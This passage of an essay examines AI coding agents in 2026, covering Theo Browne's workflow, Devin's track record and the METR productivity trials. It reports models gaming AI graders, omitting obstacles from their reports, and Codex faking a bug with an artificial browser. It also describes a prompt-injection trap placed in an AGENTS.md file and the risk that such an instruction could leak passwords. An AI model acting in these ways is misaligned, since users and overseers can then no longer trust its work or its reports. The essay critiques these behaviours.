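The count is decent evidence that this way of working suited him. With tasks this small, a failure wastes a few minutes and two sentences of typing, so a 10% failure rate is tolerable. Answer.AI's testers, by contrast, had lost hours trying to rescue Devin's attempts. A fair test of the agent would need people other than Browne to write the tasks in advance, include some from an old and messy codebase, and check the results again a few weeks later.

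His habits had changed at least as much as his tools. In the banner video he had advised programmers to open a pull request even when working alone. On Lakebed he opened few, and only for changes that deserved extra scrutiny, such as those affecting security or hosting. He wanted a human reviewer as well as automated ones for those changes, and he had the agent keep revising until an automated reviewer found no more problems. He now thought that programmers who spent more time looking at the code than at their conversation with the agent were falling behind. He was running 20 threads a day, and probably could not have read every line as carefully as he had once recommended.

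### Newer models, and Devin

A workflow that suits one model may not suit its successor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new model for the hardest projects, with better results from fewer tokens. Mowshowitz (2026) reported a mostly negative reception in his AI newsletter issue *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. It also seemed very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user had in mind.

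Browne's May workflow is vulnerable to both faults. A two-sentence prompt leaves the model to infer most of what he wants, and an agent that revises until an automated reviewer approves may produce code that only satisfies the reviewer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". So a more capable model could need longer prompts and closer reading than GPT-5.5 did, and Browne's failure count from May doesn't show how such a model would perform.

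Browne seems never to have published a verdict on any 2026 version of Devin. His praise for Opus 4.5 and Codex does not show what he thinks of it, because Devin has its own harness and Cognition decides what the agent may do unsupervised. He would presumably expect Devin to have improved along with the models, but that is an inference from his general view, which he formed using other companies' agents.

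## How far agents work without supervision in 2026

Browne still accepts much of the case against leaving agents alone. In his May 2026 video *Prime is right about AI*, he answered recent criticisms from ThePrimeagen, and YouTube Summaries lists three that he conceded: careless, vibe-coded pull requests are taking up more and more of reviewers' time; beginners who let an agent do everything stop developing an intuition for code; and tools that merge an agent's work without a human check do harm at any scale.

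### ThePrimeagen's case and Browne's reply

ThePrimeagen returned to the careless pull requests in June, in a video about a trap set by Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops a terminal program called Ghostty. Hashimoto had added an instruction to Ghostty's AGENTS.md file telling coding agents never to open a pull request. If the user asked for one anyway, the agent was to add a file reading "I'm a sad, dumb little AI driver with no real skills." Anyone who reviewed their changes before submitting them would notice the line, and Hashimoto bans people who miss it. ThePrimeagen sided with him completely, according to YouTube Summaries' *Prompt Injection as a Filter for Lazy AI PR-Slingers* (2026).

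He objected to people submitting code they haven't read, because a stranger then has to review it and maintain it for years, as if the stranger's time were worth less. He doesn't mind unread code that stays with its author, and he generates plenty of it for his own programming setup. Some projects now restrict outside contributions. The drawing software company tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from external contributors, and Hashimoto built a system that accepts them only from people on a list of trusted contributors. These restrictions may also turn away careful newcomers.

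Hashimoto's line appeared in a pull request to Docusaurus, a Facebook project unrelated to Ghostty, so the contributor's agent was following instructions from the wrong project. ThePrimeagen thought this was the more serious problem. A malicious instruction could have made the agent copy passwords into the pull request, where anyone could read them. Human review before merging comes too late to prevent that, so the user has to limit what the agent can access. Browne had set up Codex to run commands without asking him.

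ThePrimeagen, who is not against AI, thinks it makes experience more valuable. *AI Amplifies Experience*, a machine-made summary of one of his talks, gives the example of an AI that proposed solving a trivial web problem by forking Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. That would mean maintaining a separate copy of a program that takes six hours to compile. An experienced programmer would reject the plan immediately, but an agent could start on it at once, and all later work would depend on it.

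Browne replied in May that process was at fault, not the technology, and that experienced engineers who use agents as power tools can get more done than before. He thought the market for writing routine code was collapsing, but not the market for engineers who understand systems. This is so close to ThePrimeagen's view that the two seem to disagree mostly about emphasis.

Blaming the process makes sense for careless pull requests, because most of them would disappear if contributors read their own changes. But that remedy requires a human to supervise the agent's work. A tool for skilled developers is also a more modest product than the AI software engineer that Cognition advertised in 2024.

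A change of process is less likely to help beginners. In a video of 11 May, covered by YouTube Summaries' *On "Agentic coding is a trap" post* (2026), Browne compared AI to a slot machine that lets weak developers avoid the pain of feeling dumb, which is when he thinks people learn. He also described fixing an outage at Ping by pasting the error into Codex, having three agents pursue different theories in parallel, and checking their answers against the error logs. He said this would not have worked if he hadn't known the system. He cited an Anthropic study for the worry that overusing Claude erodes the skills people need to use it well. Browne advises being willing to feel stupid, which is hard for a beginner with a deadline.

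Unsupervised people make bad mistakes too. YouTube Summaries' *AI raises the floor for weak engineers* retells Browne's story of a principal engineer at Twitch who was solely responsible for a blog post announcing a feature. The engineer turned the demonstration videos into 200-megabyte animated images, which made the page about a gigabyte. Browne thinks Claude Code would have done better. He may well be right, and a company deciding whether to trust an agent should compare it with the people it actually employs. But the story also shows what can happen when nobody checks the work.

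### What became of Devin

Cognition now relies heavily on Devin for its own programming. Devin made 16% of the commits (saved sets of changes) in the company's repositories in January 2026 and 80% in March, according to *The Age of Async Agents*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Cognition co-founder Walden Yan. Yan recalled that merged pull requests had grown sevenfold in two or three months, while the engineering staff grew by about 10%.

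Devin's share of commits is a poor measure of how much of the work it did. If an engineer saves 500 lines in one commit and Devin saves 40 lines across four, Devin has made 80% of the commits. The share also leaves out who decided what to build, how many of Devin's attempts people discarded, and how long they spent reviewing the rest. Humans didn't necessarily write the code in the other 84% of January's commits, because an engineer who uses a different agent on a laptop will usually commit the result under their own name.

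Switching between tools could explain much of the jump. Suppose there were 100 commits in January, 16 of them Devin's. If Devin's commits then grew sevenfold, like its merged pull requests, it would have made 112 in March. For those to be 80% of the total, everyone else's commits would have fallen from 84 to 28, and the company's total would have risen by only 40%. The two figures may not cover the same period, and Devin may now make more commits per pull request, so the true increase could be quite different.

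Pull requests have also multiplied outside Cognition. Willison posted a chart from a conference keynote showing 220 million merged per month across GitHub, after a long period in which the number hardly rose. More pull requests need not mean better software. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) noted that Uber's heaviest AI users produced 52% more pull requests than colleagues who used AI less, but that Uber did not mention product quality when it reported this.

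Yan's most useful evidence about autonomy is an experiment in which Cognition's engineers tried to build real products purely by vibe coding, merging everything automatically with no code review. With the best models of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks. By then, changing the colour of a button meant finding ten implementations of it, one in a slightly different shade, and the team went back to reviewing code. Yan has an incentive to exaggerate what Devin can do without people, so his account of this failure is easier to believe than his growth figures.

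Cole Murray, who builds open-source software for running agents and was interviewed alongside Yan, said the decay spreads because agents copy the patterns they find in a codebase. If one engineer accepts sloppy code without reading it, the agent produces more like it. "Your code base regresses to your worst engineer", he said. He recommended regular clean-ups to remove duplicates, and expected that people would need to keep looking at code for a while. The interviewer, known as swyx, suggested a compromise in which a human approves any change to how the parts of a program communicate, and agents work freely inside each part.

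Experienced programmers can also slip into not reading code. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) wrote that he was disturbed to realize the two practices had begun to converge in his own work.

Yan also thinks deep expertise still matters for infrastructure. Several friends of his who were building agents found that text searches ran very slowly on their agents' machines, so they set out to build custom search indexes. Cognition's engineers had met the same problem earlier and found that the machines kept their files on a remote service, so every search sent requests over a network. Yan assumed his friends had taken the harder route because they were relying on AI, but he didn't know this.

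Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, said the company's engineers "don't type code anymore" in *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, an interview Anthropic published to promote its models. People at Cognition still make the higher-level decisions and trade-offs. Wu considers Devin successful when it completes a well-scoped ticket and somebody merges the pull request. Writing such a ticket is a large part of an engineer's job. Wu said users routinely leave out things the agent needs to know, and that a wrong start sends the whole attempt off course.

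He also said that before the current models, results varied so much that an agent "just wasn't reliable enough to trust autonomously". Answer.AI's testers had made a similar complaint after Devin completed 3 of their 20 tasks. Wu's remark suggests that the problem was real and not just due to users' inexperience. But Cognition's figures don't include a success rate on tasks chosen by outsiders, so they don't show how much Devin has improved since then.

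### Whether experienced programmers get faster

Browne's claim that experienced engineers gain from agents is easier to test than Cognition's figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 and published it that July as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

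The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Browne also estimates his gains from experience, so he could be making the same mistake. The slowdown may be weak evidence about 2026, because the group was small, the tools were early ones, and the developers knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add.

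METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, while the new recruits took about 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so both included zero change.

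METR suspected that the real gain was larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and these may be the tasks where it helps most. Others declined to take part. The time spent on one task was also hard to record when a developer ran several agents at once. METR considered the data too weak to estimate the size of the speedup and decided to redesign the experiment.

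The change between the two trials fits Browne's account of a leap in late 2025 but is too uncertain to confirm it. Neither trial tested an agent working alone. The developers chose how to use the AI and were responsible for the result, so even a large speedup would support Browne's view of AI as a power tool more than Cognition's view of it as a software engineer.

### Whether to believe an agent's report

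People who stop watching an agent work have to rely on what it tells them afterwards. According to OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

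An omission like this can do more harm than an open failure. Suppose an agent has to check a set of invoices against last year's records and cannot find the records. The user could supply them in a minute if the agent reported that they were missing, but has no reason to check again if it just reports that the invoices look fine. The problem may even be worse with a better-behaved model, because people supervise it less.

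Asking an agent for evidence helps only if the evidence is real. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a convincing video from Codex that showed a feature working before a change and failing after it. Something felt wrong, so he tried it by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. He still went on to use agents more and more.

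Devin also sends its users videos of itself testing its changes. The Latent Space interviewer said that once he had seen one, he no longer needed to look at the code: "I know it works." But a video can accurately record a test of the wrong thing. Yan pointed out that an agent may have to run several services together, log in as an administrator or switch on a hidden feature before a change has any visible effect. Tests written by someone else and run on a machine the agent cannot alter are better evidence than the agent's own recording.

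The interviewer also has money at stake. swyx, in *Advising & investing*, lists Cognition as one of his two largest shareholdings.

### What Browne stands to gain

Browne has financial interests to consider. TBPN Digest's *Theo Browne on Ping Labs, building creator tools after Twitch* (2025) reports that he built T3 Chat, an app for talking to AI models that he says is the fastest-growing independent app of its kind, and that he has invested in more than 100 Y Combinator companies. Some of those companies probably sell coding tools or depend on them.

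Lakebed, his cloud hosting service, gives him a more direct interest in his argument. In his July talk, he urged programmers to attempt much bigger products and said a platform for hosting them was coming soon. If they take his advice, he has more potential customers.

Browne says he isn't selling anything with T3 Code. The project's GitHub introduction includes the question "Wait, what are you selling me?" and the answer "Nothing." Copes, in *A deep dive into T3 Code*, also describes the app as free and open source. It can still bring Browne attention and users for his other products. In the 11 May video, he dismissed the fear of depending on one AI company as a "skill issue" and recommended T3 Code as a way to switch between companies. The advice is reasonable because the app works with subscriptions people already have, but it also promotes his own product.

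Browne's sponsors have included CodeRabbit, which appears on his GitHub page, *Become a sponsor to Theo Browne*. He had called its automated reviews helpful but no substitute for a human, a reservation that a company selling them would be unlikely to welcome.

These interests give Browne a reason to praise agents in general, but less reason to favour one company's agent, because T3 Code works with both Claude Code and Codex. So they are a stronger reason to doubt his estimates of how much agents can do than to doubt his preference for Codex. His warnings about unread code and untrained beginners deserve more trust, since they could put off potential users of his products.
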